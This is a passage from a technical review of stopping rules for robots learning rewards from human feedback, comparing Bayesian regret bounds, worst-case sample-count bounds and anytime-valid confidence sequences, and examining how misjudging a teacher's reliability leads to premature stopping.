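Trinh and colleagues then replaced some of the optimal demonstrations with suboptimal ones. Identification accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The false positive rate rose sooner, but stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal. The number of demonstrations the robot requested varied by about 6% in either direction, with no clear trend.

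With a less reliable teacher, the learner made more mistakes but asked for about the same amount of feedback, when ideally it would have asked for more. This is probably because β stayed fixed, so the learner gave careless demonstrations as much weight as careful ones. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating the demonstrator's reliability in a calibration stage before teaching starts.

In the two discrete tasks, letting the robot request demonstrations in the states where the VaR of its loss was highest cut the share of states it needed by 13% on average, under both definitions of sufficiency. Accuracy did not fall. The experiments did not include active queries in the continuous tasks.

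The rule for improvement over a baseline also scored well:

| Improvement required | F1, discrete tasks | F1, continuous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Trinh and colleagues attribute the decline in the discrete tasks to needless requests. The learner uses a cautious lower bound on its improvement, so when the target is demanding, it often keeps requesting feedback even though its policy is already good enough. For someone upgrading a robot that already works safely, this error is less harmful than stopping too early.

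### Eleven people and two tasks

The user study had 11 participants, recruited on a university campus. Each taught the robot six times, using each of the three rules once in the gridworld and once in the driving task, without knowing which rule was in use. In the gridworld, they received a reward function, shown as colours with values. For driving, they chose their own weights for lanes, collisions and dirt. They demonstrated one state and action at a time until the robot signalled that it had enough demonstrations, and then rated the final policy from 1 to 5. The regret rule used ε = 0.3, the convergence rule used a patience of 3, and the held-out rule set aside every fifth demonstration.

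| | Regret | Convergence | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states needed | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Gridworld: mean rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states needed | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving: mean rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer states than either alternative in both tasks. Its policies also had the highest average ratings, but the differences were not significant (p between 0.05 and 0.1).

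That may partly reflect the choice of test. Every participant rated policies from all three rules, but the Kruskal-Wallis test treats the ratings as if they came from separate groups. If some participants rate more generously than others, that variation can hide a real difference between the rules. A test for matched data, such as Friedman's, compares ratings within each person. With 11 participants, though, any test would miss a modest difference.

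The ranking of the rules also changed with human teachers. In the simulated discrete tasks, convergence had needed fewer demonstrations than the regret rule, but with human teachers it needed at least twice as many. The regret rule needed over 60% fewer than it had in simulation at the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people pick informative demonstrations, whereas the simulated teacher picked states at random. This would explain both changes. An informative demonstration narrows the posterior, so the regret rule stops sooner, but it also often changes the policy, which restarts the patience count for convergence.

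A rule can also need few demonstrations because it stops too soon, and the study doesn't report true regret for the policies its participants taught. This could have been calculated, because the participants' reward functions were either assigned or written down. The ratings offer only some reassurance, since people have trouble judging a policy by inspecting it. Suboptimal demonstrations made up 14% of the total in the gridworld and 8% in driving. Both shares are within the range where the simulated false positive rate stayed below 5%, but that result applies to the participants only if human mistakes resemble the simulated ones.

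### Four types of feedback

Larian, Belsare and colleagues tracked the regret bound in a gridworld as one type of feedback accumulated, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The learner received up to 15 demonstrations, or up to 40 comparisons, corrections or stops.

The bound on regret was near zero after four demonstrations. Corrections lowered regret more slowly than demonstrations but faster than comparisons. With comparisons, the bound dropped at first and then levelled off above zero. With stops, it fluctuated and never settled. A learner using the regret rule with a strict ε would therefore finish first with demonstrations and might never finish with stops.

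This ranking compares pieces of feedback without accounting for the effort each one takes. A demonstration can show many decisions, while a comparison is a single choice between two trajectories, and pressing a stop button takes almost no work. Larian and colleagues leave the balance between burden and information to future work. Until someone measures it, a householder can't tell from the results whether four demonstrations are less trouble than 40 comparisons.

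They then compared the regret, convergence and entropy rules on a 5 × 5 gridworld, with these F1 scores:

| Rule | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Convergence | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Larian and colleagues conclude that the regret rule is the more reliable one across feedback types. It does have the highest score in three of the four columns, but most of these scores are very low. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the number of errors per correct declaration:

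```
(FP + FN) / TP  =  2 × (1/F1 − 1)
```

An F1 of 0.89 corresponds to one error for every four correct declarations. An F1 of 0.20 corresponds to eight errors for every correct declaration, and 0.05 to 38. These ratios are only a guide, because the scores in the table are averages over several thresholds. The regret rule worked fairly well with demonstrations, but no rule worked with the other three types of feedback, at least at the feedback amounts and thresholds tested.

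Corrections reduced regret faster than comparisons, but the regret rule had a lower F1 score with corrections. This may be because corrections produced a good policy well before the learner could be confident in it. Each request for feedback in the meantime would count as a false negative, so more effective feedback could lower the score.

### The result for emergency stops

Convergence scored 0.07 with stops, and the regret rule scored 0.05. The paper gives no error bars or significance test for these scores, and a gap of 0.02 could be chance. Suppose each of 20 runs counts as one case. If convergence made 20 errors and no correct declarations at some patience setting, its F1 there would be 0. Replacing one error with a correct declaration would raise that F1 to 1/(1 + 19/2), or 0.095, and the average over five settings by 0.019.

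Larian and colleagues explain the gap by saying that stops barely change the entropy, so the convergence rule is met even though the policy still has high regret. This explanation assumes that the rule ends learning when the *entropy* has settled for p steps, but in the experimental setup and the appendix, it does so when the *policy* has stayed the same for p steps. The two versions can give different results because entropy can keep falling while the policy stays the same, as it would for a courier learning to tell h1 from h2, and a policy can switch between two nearly equal routes while the entropy hardly changes. Anyone who wants to reproduce the table has to check the code to see which version produced it.

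Both versions of the rule stop because the feedback is teaching the learner very little. Stopping counts as a true positive only if the policy happens to be good at that point, so the higher F1 is not a reason to prefer convergence for a robot that learns from stops.

Stops can still be useful despite the low scores. *MAVRL*, which models a stop as a reaction to accumulated regret, trained policies on 256 simulated stops alone. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an approximately optimal one, its policies scored 84.1, 90.0 and 46.1 in three gridworlds, equivalent to an nEVD of about 0.16, 0.10 and 0.54. The learner had over six times as many stops as in Larian and colleagues' experiment and used a different model of why people press the button, so it is unclear which made the difference. *MAVRL* did not test a rule for deciding when the learner had received enough feedback.

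### Why comparisons did not allow the earliest stop

In theory, comparisons are the most informative of the four types of feedback. Larian, Belsare and colleagues showed this on a 2 × 3 grid with two reward weights, where comparisons left the smallest region of possible weights, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. This is because a person can compare any two trajectories, while a correction only compares trajectories that begin in the same state, and a demonstration only shows that one trajectory is at least as good as the rest, without ranking the rest. Each of these other types amounts to a special case of comparison, so a complete set of comparisons includes all the information they could provide.

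However, they used three million comparisons to draw that region, while the learner in the stopping experiment had 40. Larian, Lin and colleagues partly filled this gap by measuring the region left after 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, with 100 random samples at each step. One demonstration confined the weights to a narrow wedge, and it took 15 to 20 comparisons to shrink the region to nearly the size that demonstrations left. Corrections and stops levelled off at much larger regions, because repeated feedback of these types tends to rule out the same rewards. Demonstrations left the smallest region for every amount of feedback tested.

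The theoretical ranking assumes far more feedback than a person would give. It is also the wrong measure for deciding when to stop, since much of the information a full ranking adds is about the order of bad trajectories, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. In the courier example, the householder compares the best route with both of the others at once by demonstrating the path.

Corrections illustrate the same point. After 20 pieces of feedback, they left a larger region of weights than comparisons did but lowered regret faster. Larian, Lin and colleagues observe that corrections steer the robot towards its goal, which helps to explain the faster drop. The two trajectories in a random comparison, by contrast, may differ only in how they wander.

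The ranking also depends on the task. In a gridworld with lava, where the system picked its questions at random, Larian, Lin and colleagues found that stops led to lower regret than comparisons. People mostly stop the robot just before it enters the lava, the mistake that matters most in that task, whereas two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava. When an algorithm chose the environments and questions instead, demonstrations, comparisons and corrections all brought the mean regret over 50 layouts to zero, while stops left a mean regret of 0.188. The choice of feedback type should therefore depend on which mistakes each type is likely to reveal in the task.

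### What F1 hides

F1 gives a premature stop the same weight as a needless request. Suppose two rules each make 80 correct declarations and 20 errors, but the first rule's errors are all premature stops and the second's are all needless requests. Both have an F1 of 80/90, or 0.89. If a premature stop is 19 times as bad as a needless request, as a confidence level of 0.95 implies, the first rule's errors total 380 units of harm and the second's total 20. The same study thus sets α as if premature stops were much worse, but scores the results with a measure that weights both errors equally.

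A high F1 limits the number of premature stops, but only loosely. At an F1 of 0.95, there are about 0.105 errors for each correct declaration. The share of the robot's declarations that are wrong can then range from zero, if every error is a needless request, to 9.5%, if every error is a premature stop. Trinh and colleagues avoid this ambiguity for the baseline-improvement rule by naming the type of error, but the F1 table from Larian and colleagues doesn't separate the two types.

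The definition also doesn't specify what counts as one case. If each teaching session counts once, a learner that asks ten needless questions and then stops correctly has made no error. If every check counts, the same session has one true positive and ten false negatives, with an F1 of 1/(1 + 5), or 0.17. Counting every check penalises a rule that stops late for each needless question, but penalises a rule that stops early at most once per session, because stopping ends the session. This may partly explain the low scores with comparisons, corrections and stops, though neither paper reports which way it counted.

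F1 also ignores how bad a premature stop is. With ε at 0.3, it treats a courier whose nEVD is 0.31 the same as one whose nEVD is 2.25. A user needs to know the share of declarations that were premature, the regret in those cases, the number of needless requests, and the number of sessions that ended without a declaration, all of which simulations can measure.

### Averages over unequal thresholds

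The table by Larian and colleagues averages each rule's F1 over a range of settings, but the ranges are not equivalent. For the regret rule, ε ran from 0.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. Nobody would choose the five values above 1 in practice, because they let the rule accept a policy worse than random.

For the entropy rule, seven of the twelve thresholds were above 0.25, where the plot of average confidence scores ends. If no run reached those seven, their F1 was 0, and the average across all twelve could be at most 5/12, or 0.42. The entropy rule's average F1 of 0.17 with demonstrations is therefore probably due in part to the choice of thresholds. There are good reasons to expect an entropy rule to do worse than a regret rule, but this experiment can't show by how much.

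The entropy and convergence rules have no ε, so scoring them requires choosing what level of true regret counts as sufficient. The appendix defines a true positive as a declaration made when "the condition for sufficiency is satisfied", but it does not give that level.

Trinh and colleagues' design is clearer, although they too chose some settings after seeing the results. Picking the best two of five settings for each rival tends to make the rivals look better than they would in practice, since a real user has to fix the patience before teaching starts. That makes the regret rule's wins more convincing. But they judged "best" by their own view of how to trade accuracy against demonstrations, and another view might have favoured a longer patience. The user study avoids this problem because it used the middle setting for each rule.

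### Simulated teachers and small tasks

Apart from the user study, all the feedback in these comparisons came from simulated teachers whose reward was a weighted sum of features that the learner also knew. This makes the problem much easier for the regret rule. Suppose the true reward is a random draw from the learner's prior and the teacher's choices follow the learner's model exactly. Then, after any fixed amount of feedback, the exact 95% VaR is at least as high as the true regret in at least 95% of cases. This follows from the definition of a posterior, so an experiment under these conditions mainly tests whether the sampler and the code work.

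Unlike this ideal, Trinh and colleagues' simulated demonstrator never made mistakes, except in the noise test. This mismatch is probably favourable for a learner that allows for mistakes, because the demonstrator is more reliable than the learner assumes. The opposite mismatch can seriously hurt performance. When *MAVRL* tested learners that underestimated how noisy their demonstrators were, with demonstrations as the only feedback, scores fell from 80.4 to 15.0 in one gridworld and from 95.0 to 9.9 in another. Such mismatches are probably common, since *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* observes that earlier work typically sets a constant reliability level regardless of the type or quality of the feedback.

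The tasks were also small. Larian, Belsare and colleagues compared the rules only in a gridworld. Trinh and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, but their user study covered only the two discrete ones. None of the experiments involved a physical robot, and in all of them the learner could compute or closely approximate the best policy for each sampled reward.

Nearly all of this evidence also comes from one research group. Daniel Brown is the last author of both comparisons and of the work by Larian, Lin and colleagues, and he co-wrote the earlier papers that introduced the VaR bound. Both comparisons report some results unfavorable to the regret rule, such as the lack of a significant advantage in F1 over held-out agreement and the lower score with stops. But the people who proposed the rule also chose the competing rules, their settings and the measure of success. A short search of work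 from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of either comparison and no other group testing these stopping rules against each other.

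## Worst-case guarantees and repeated checks

The 95% in the regret rule is an average over the learner's prior, but a courier serves one household, which may be of a kind that had low probability under that prior. Older methods guarantee a small loss under every reward function in a large class, without needing a prior.

### Counting demonstrations with Hoeffding's inequality

Abbeel and Ng's learner records how much of each feature the expert accumulates along a trajectory, with later steps discounted, and averages these totals over the demonstrations. It doesn't try to identify the reward. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy whose expected totals match the expert's has the same value as the expert's policy, whatever the weights. To find such a policy, the learner looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms all of the learner's earlier policies by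 the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. It then follows a random mixture of the policies it has found. The search requires no further feedback, so the demonstrations are needed only to estimate the averages.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of demonstrations needed for that. If m independent numbers all lie between 0 and 1, then

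```
P( |their average − the true mean| > τ )  ≤  2·exp(−2τ²m)
```

Suppose the courier must estimate the share of a householder's trips that cross the lawn to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives 738 trips. Halving the margin to 0.025 takes 2,952 trips, four times as many, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of m.

With k features, the learner needs k such averages to be accurate at once. Each discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ brings it into the range from 0 to 1. Abbeel and Ng allow each scaled average an error of τ = ε(1 − γ)/(2√k) and add up the k failure probabilities. Requiring the sum to be at most δ gives

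```
m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))²  ×  ln(2k/δ)
```

With at least this many trajectories, the value of the learner's policy is within ε of the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ. The result assumes that the learner knows the features and can compute the best policy for any weights, that the trajectories are independent, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. It requires no prior or β, and the expert may err in any way. However, the guarantee is relative to the expert, so it limits regret only to the extent that the expert is close to optimal.

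Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that a learner that matches a poor expert is sure to do almost as badly. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst beside the expert's. If the designers know which features are good and which are bad, the learner can sometimes beat the expert under all the remaining weights. The formula for the number of trajectories is

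```
m ≥ 2 / (ε'(1 − γ))²  ×  ln(2k/δ),     with ε' at most ε/3
```

The factor k disappears because the weights sum to 1, so the error in a policy's value is at most the largest error in any single feature. But using ε/3 instead of ε multiplies the required number of demonstrations by nine, so with fewer than nine features this formula gives a larger number than the earlier one.

### Why the counts run into millions

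Trinh and colleagues computed both counts for a set of gridworlds at 95% confidence:

| Threshold | 2004 formula | 2007 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,624,056 | 3,654,126 |
| 0.2 | 406,014 | 913,532 |
| 0.5 | 64,963 | 146,166 |

The paper's own rule needed demonstrations in only some cells of a small grid. The paper concludes that the older bounds are highly impractical for deciding when demonstrations suffice. That is true, but the rule and the bounds aren't directly comparable.

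The paper appears to use the wrong units for ε in the two formulas. It does not list its inputs, but four features, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05 reproduce every count if the nEVD threshold is used as ε. However, ε should be in raw reward units, and with γ = 0.95 a return can be as large as 20. If the best policy in a grid earned 10 more than a random one, an nEVD of 0.1 would be a raw regret of 1. The 2004 formula would then give 16,241 trajectories, which is still far too many but a hundredth of the published 1.6 million.

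The 95% also means something different in each method. In the older bounds, it is the share of repeated teaching sessions in which the guarantee holds, whichever reward is true and however the expert behaves. In the regret rule, it is a share of the posterior, assuming the Boltzmann model and the prior are right. Much of the saving comes from the Boltzmann model, because a learner that assumes the expert mostly chooses well can rule out many rewards after one action. Hoeffding's inequality treats the expert's trajectories as random numbers and uses no information about the alternatives the expert passed up. The difference in units favours the older bounds, which count whole trajectories, while each demonstration in Trinh and colleagues' gridworlds was a single action.

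A worst-case bound can also far exceed the number of demonstrations a learner needs in practice. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128 × 128 grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. Even for an ε of 10, a tenth of the largest possible return, their formula requires about 100,000 trajectories at 95% confidence. In the experiment, the learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few. The formula has to cover the least favourable expert and environment, and it fixes the count before the first demonstration, so the count stays the same even if the case turns out to be easy.

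Stronger assumptions improve the rate. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers a learner that is given a model of how actions change the state, and an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. A householder who sometimes takes the path and sometimes the road would break this second assumption. When both assumptions hold, the learner can copy the expert exactly in every state the expert has visited, so it makes errors only in unvisited states. The bound on the loss then falls with 1/N for N demonstrations instead of 1/√N, so halving it takes twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many.

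### Checking after every answer

Fixing the count in advance involves a single decision, while the regret rule checks after every piece of feedback and stops the first time a check succeeds. Repeated checking is a well-known source of error in classical statistics, because each look at the data is another chance to draw a wrong conclusion.

An exact posterior remains valid under repeated checks in one sense. The decision to stop depends only on the feedback, which the posterior already takes into account, so stopping adds no information about the reward. Whenever the learner stops, the posterior probability that its regret is acceptable is at least α. Over many households drawn from the prior, the learner will therefore stop too early in at most a share 1 − α of them, however often it checks.

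This guarantee can be worthless for one fixed household. Suppose the courier's prior is belief A, which puts probability 0.96 on h1 and h2 together. With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.95, the courier passes the test before asking anything and takes the path. That choice is right for 96% of households drawn from the prior, but always wrong for a household with reward h4.

The average does limit how bad things can get for a hypothesis with a substantial prior. If a reward has prior probability p, its premature stops alone can't exceed the total allowance of 1 − α, so

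```
chance of a premature stop if this reward is true  ≤  (1 − α) / p
```

With four equally likely hypotheses and α = 0.95, the limit is 20% for each. Raising α to 0.9875 lowers it to 5%. For h4 in belief A, where p = 0.02, the formula at α = 0.95 gives 250%, which exceeds 100% and so sets no limit. With continuous weights, each individual reward has prior probability zero, so the argument fails for all of them.

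### Sampling error adds up

The immunity also requires an exact posterior. A learner that works with samples uses the order-statistic bound, which may be too low in 5% of checks. Trinh and colleagues' pseudocode computes the bound's position in the sorted list of samples once, before teaching begins, and reuses that position with fresh samples after every demonstration. If 20 checks each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one bound is too low is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

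That figure is an upper limit on the harm. A bound that is too low matters only if it drops to ε or below while the true VaR is still above ε. Early in teaching, the VaR is usually so high that a small error does not bring the bound down to ε. The danger is greatest when the VaR stays just above ε for many checks in a row, as it may when the feedback is repetitive.

The remedy is to give each check a smaller share of the error. Let δ be the total probability of error that the user will accept, and allow check number t an error of

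```
δ / ( t(t + 1) )
```

The shares are δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, and they add up to δ however long teaching lasts. With δ = 0.05, the 20th check may fail with probability 0.05/420, or about 0.00012. For a 95% quantile, the minimum sample size is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is no larger than the check's share. This is 72 at the first check, 177 at the 20th and 239 at the 100th, compared with 59 for a single check at 5%. With 1,000 independent samples, a learner would use place 974 at the 20th check, compared with place 962 for a single check at 5%.

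If the designers know that there will be at most 20 checks, they can divide the error evenly, at 0.0025 per check. Each check then needs at least 117 samples. Either way, the correction requires only more computing, so there is little reason to leave it out. It only makes the samples represent the posterior faithfully, so it doesn't protect a household with an unlikely reward.

### Bounds that hold at every moment

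Bandit researchers have studied repeated checks without a prior. In a bandit problem, the learner tries options (arms) and receives a noisy reward from each. In the fixed-confidence version, it must stop as soon as it can name the best arm with a chance of error of at most δ, whatever the true average rewards are. Track-and-Stop, a well-known method that Garivier and Kaufmann introduced in 2016, combines a rule for distributing the trials among the arms with a rule for stopping.

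The stopping rule uses a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR). For each rival, the learner finds the averages that best explain the data if the leading arm is the best, and those that best explain it if the rival is at least as good. The logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is the evidence for the leading arm. The learner stops when this evidence exceeds a boundary for every rival. Because the learner checks repeatedly, the boundary must be higher than for a single test, so that the evidence for a wrong conclusion would probably *never* cross it.

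The proofs often rely on Ville's inequality, which concerns fair games. If a gambler starts with 1 unit, bets at fair odds and can never go into debt, the chance of ever holding 20 units or more is at most 1/20. To test a hypothesis, a statistician designs bets that would be fair if the hypothesis were true and rejects it if the wealth reaches 20. A true hypothesis then has at most a 5% chance of ever being rejected, no matter how many times the statistician checks. If the statistician tests every possible value of an unknown quantity this way, the values not yet rejected at each step form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability at least 95%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has this guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance.

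Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Precision-Guaranteed Stopping Rules for Contextual Learning*, apply this approach to learners that pick an action for each context, such as an order quantity for each shop and week. With noise variances estimated from the data, the evidence that action a is better than action b is

```
evidence = (mean_a − mean_b + slack)²  /  ( 2·(var_a/n_a + var_b/n_b) )
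```

where the slack is a difference too small to matter. If both actions have n observations, the boundary grows roughly as ln(1/δ) + ln(n + 1).

Suppose the householder rates every delivery, the path averages one point more than the lawn, and the ratings of each route have a variance of 4. With no slack, the evidence after n ratings of each route is n/16. A single one-sided test at the 5% level would accept this difference after 22 ratings of each route. A courier that checks after every rating needs 136 ratings of each route, by the exact formula of Ding and colleagues. The courier can stop much sooner if the difference is larger, which a fixed sample size would not allow.

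Other boundaries grow more slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, and are eventually lower. But at δ = 0.05, the one that Ding and colleagues tested stays above their own boundary until the number of observations passes 100 million, so the slower growth is irrelevant for feedback from people.

### Two stopping rules from 2026

Ding and colleagues prove two guarantees, each with probability at least 1 − δ. The first is that the chosen action is close enough to the best one in a randomly drawn context. The second is that the policy's average value over all contexts is close enough to the best possible. The second closely resembles the definition of sufficient feedback, except that the truth is fixed and the probability is over repeated data collection. To check it, the learner computes an upper bound on its regret in each context and averages the bounds, weighted by how often each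 context occurs. It stops when this average is at most ε.

The theorem assumes that the noise is normal and independent, that there are finitely many contexts and actions, and that the learner knows how often each context occurs. It doesn't matter who chose the samples, so the data may combine old records, simulations and live trials. In tests on three artificial problems at 95% confidence, each repeated 1,000 times, the second guarantee required these average numbers of samples:

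| Problem | New boundary | Earlier boundary, same sampling | KN procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,339 | 108,845 | 17,538 |
| 2 | 981 | 13,462 | 1,879 |
| 3 | 20,279 | 225,528 | 37,295 |

In the first comparison, both learners sampled in the same way, so the new boundary accounts for the drop of about 90% in the number of samples. The new rule was also compared with KN, an established procedure for finding the best of several simulated systems. It needed 7 to 33% fewer samples than KN for the first guarantee and 41 to 48% fewer for the second, though part of that saving may come from a better sampling method. All the methods reached the required precision, so the older rules took more samples than they needed.

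Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, deal with a search for the highest point of a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the result of a physical experiment. The learner models the function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. It next evaluates the point with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the predicted value plus a multiple of the uncertainty. In the simplest version of the stopping rule, the regret at that point is at most

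```
2·√b_t × (uncertainty at the point)  +  1/t²
```

where b_t grows slowly with the number of evaluations t. The learner stops when the bound drops below ε. The point it returns is then within ε of the maximum with probability at least 1 − δ. To keep this valid at every check, the proof gives evaluation t a share of the error proportional to 1/t², much like the shares δ/(t(t + 1)).

Wang and colleagues also tighten the bound, partly by treating the two terms of the regret differently. The data determine the learner's next point, so a single confidence interval is enough for it. The best point could be anywhere, so the proof has to cover a grid of candidates. They report that, in experiments on artificial and real tasks, their criteria saved evaluations and found solutions at least as good as those of competing rules.

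Their guarantee depends on a prior, because they assume that the function is drawn at random from the Gaussian process in the learner's model. The 1 − δ is therefore again an average over functions, and dividing the allowed error probability among the checks doesn't guarantee 1 − δ for each particular function.

### From noisy rewards to human answers

In both of these problems, the learner observes the quantity it wants to maximise, plus some noise. A reward learner sees only a person's choices, and needs a model of the person to connect those choices to a reward. Its policy also covers many states, and the action in one state affects which states come next, so it can't certify each state's action separately.

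Even unlimited feedback can leave several rewards possible, as with h1 and h2 when the householder never errs. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, grade each reward by how much the expert's policy would lose if that reward were true. The number of samples they need also grows with 1/ε², but those samples are used to learn how the environment works and are not questions to a person.

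With a finite list of hypotheses, Ville's inequality gives the courier a worst-case stopping rule. If a hypothesis is true, the ratio of its prior probability to its current posterior probability behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The courier therefore deletes a hypothesis once its posterior falls to a twentieth of its prior, and stops when its route has acceptable regret under every remaining hypothesis. Whichever of the four rewards is true, the chance of stopping too early is then at most 5%, regardless of the prior or the number of checks.

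Suppose the four hypotheses start equally likely, β is 0.5, and ε is 0.3. The householder first prefers the path to the road, which eliminates h4, and then prefers the path to the lawn each time the courier asks. At α = 0.95, the Bayesian rule stops after four answers in total, when h3 still has a 3% probability. The worst-case rule requires a fifth answer, which eliminates h3. If the courier starts from belief A instead, it asks nothing under the Bayesian rule but still needs the same five answers under the worst-case rule.

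The idea extends to continuous weights. Before each answer, the learner records a probability for every possible reply. It then multiplies together the probabilities it gave to the replies it actually received, and keeps every weight vector w that satisfies

```
P(all answers | w)  >  (product of the recorded probabilities) / 20
```

The true weights stay in this set forever with probability at least 95%. Poor forecasts make the set larger but not invalid, so errors in sampling from the posterior don't affect the guarantee. The learner also doesn't have to estimate the marginal likelihood from posterior samples. The guarantee still depends on the Boltzmann model and on β, because they determine the left-hand side.

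Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for comparisons of trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie at all times in an ellipsoid around the most likely weights. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the questions have tested often and wide in directions that they have hardly touched. Its squared radius is of the order of

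```
κ·( ln(1/δ) + d·ln(t/d) )  +  λ
```

for d weights and t rounds, where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The repeated checks add only the logarithm of t, so they are not the main expense.

The ellipsoid is large mainly because of the factor κ, which reflects how little the learner finds out about the size of a preference when the answer is nearly certain. For the largest differences that the courier can ask about under h2, κ is about 92. But the theorem takes the worst case over all allowed weights and trajectories. If the weight vector and the feature vectors have length at most 1 and γ is 0.95, the difference between two trajectories can be as large as 40, so κ is about 2 × 10^17. Like the bound for PAC-EIG, the ellipsoid is useful for proving that a method works, but hardly useful for deciding when a courier should stop. The set built from recorded probabilities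 does not include κ.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues run their algorithm for a number of rounds chosen beforehand and don't propose a stopping rule. To use a confidence set to decide when to stop, the learner would have to find the largest regret its policy could have under any weights in the set. The courier can do this by comparing its route with the two others. In a large task, the learner would have to search over all policies as well as all weights in the set. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that a similar search, for the pair of policies the learner is most uncertain about, is computationally intractable even with a small, finite set of states. Checking a random sample of the remaining weights is feasible but can miss the worst ones, so it gives a lower bound on the largest regret rather than the upper bound needed to stop safely.

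## How a learner comes to stop too early

Even the worst-case rules assume a formula that connects a person's choices to a reward, a list of candidate rewards, and the conditions under which the person taught. If any of these is wrong, a learner can meet its stopping rule while its true regret is still above ε.

### Rating the teacher too highly

Suppose the courier considers only two rewards, one that puts the path 1 point above the lawn and one that puts the lawn 1 point above the path. If it assumes β = 5, it becomes 99.3% sure after a single answer, so it stops there even at α = 0.99. If the householder's true β is 1, that answer is wrong 27% of the time.

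With a lower β, the learner waits until one answer has come up several times more often than the other. For a householder whose true β is 1, and with α at 0.95, the results are:

| Assumed β | Lead needed | Average number of answers | Chance of stopping on the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 12% |
| 1 (correct) | 3 | 5.9 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12.9 | 0.2% |

Assuming a β that is too high causes premature stops, and assuming one that is too low mostly costs extra answers. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* explains the danger with a simple bound. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by some gap, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most

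```
exp(−assumed β × gap)
```

so a mistake counts exponentially more heavily against the true reward as the assumed β rises. In the paper's gridworld simulations, a default β of 1 led to much more regret than a fitted β when the simulated people were less reliable than the default. Underestimating β did little harm, so the paper recommends erring on the low side. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same asymmetry. With few demonstrations, their learner predicted the expert's best action most accurately when it assumed a β below the true one.

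A low β is not always safe. Suppose there is a fifth hypothesis, h5, under which the lawn, path and road are worth 9, 10 and −20. The householder has reward h3, never makes a mistake, and answers each of the three possible comparisons five times. A courier that assumes β = 0.1 then gives h5 a probability of 98% and takes the path, whose nEVD under h3 is 0.5. At such a low β, mistakes are frequent unless the rewards differ greatly, so 15 consistent answers favour h5, which has the largest differences. At β = 0.5, the same answers favour h3.

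This example contradicts the same paper's proposition that if a person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. The proof shows that the chosen option is best under the true reward, but it doesn't compare the true reward with other rewards, as the conclusion requires. The advice to guess β too low rather than too high is still a sensible default, especially if the designers limit how large the differences in reward can be.

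### Estimating reliability for each type of feedback

The paper estimates β in a calibration phase. Researchers give a person a known reward function, ask for feedback that serves it, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. With simulated people, five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards were enough for the learner to do about as well as one that had the true β.

Each type of feedback gets its own β. In a study with seven people, the demonstration interface had slippery controls, while comparisons were easy to answer. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons. It helped most when the robot could choose which of the two to request. This choice matters because, when people are unreliable, a learner can get more information from comparisons than from demonstrations, even at the same β. A person who acts almost at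 random and has many options will mostly do uninformative things, but a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both informative. A learner that overrates demonstrations may therefore misread them and request too many.

Ordinary feedback can't replace this calibration because it can't separate β from the scale of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward. Comparisons can still show which of two teachers is more reliable. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) proves that if teachers share a reward and judge the same pair of options, the log-odds of each one's choices are proportional to that teacher's β. If one householder prefers the path to the lawn 95% of the time and another 73%, the log-odds are 2.9 and 1.0, so the first has about three times the β of the second. But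 if the second simply cares less about the grass, it would be wrong to attribute the difference to carelessness.

A single reliability value per person may also be too coarse. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own value, because people who demonstrate without guidance may attend to some features and neglect others. It fits one set of values to the initial demonstrations and another to the demonstrations people give after the robot has directed their attention to neglected features. Without this distinction, a learner could conclude that people don't care about a feature when they have only overlooked it.

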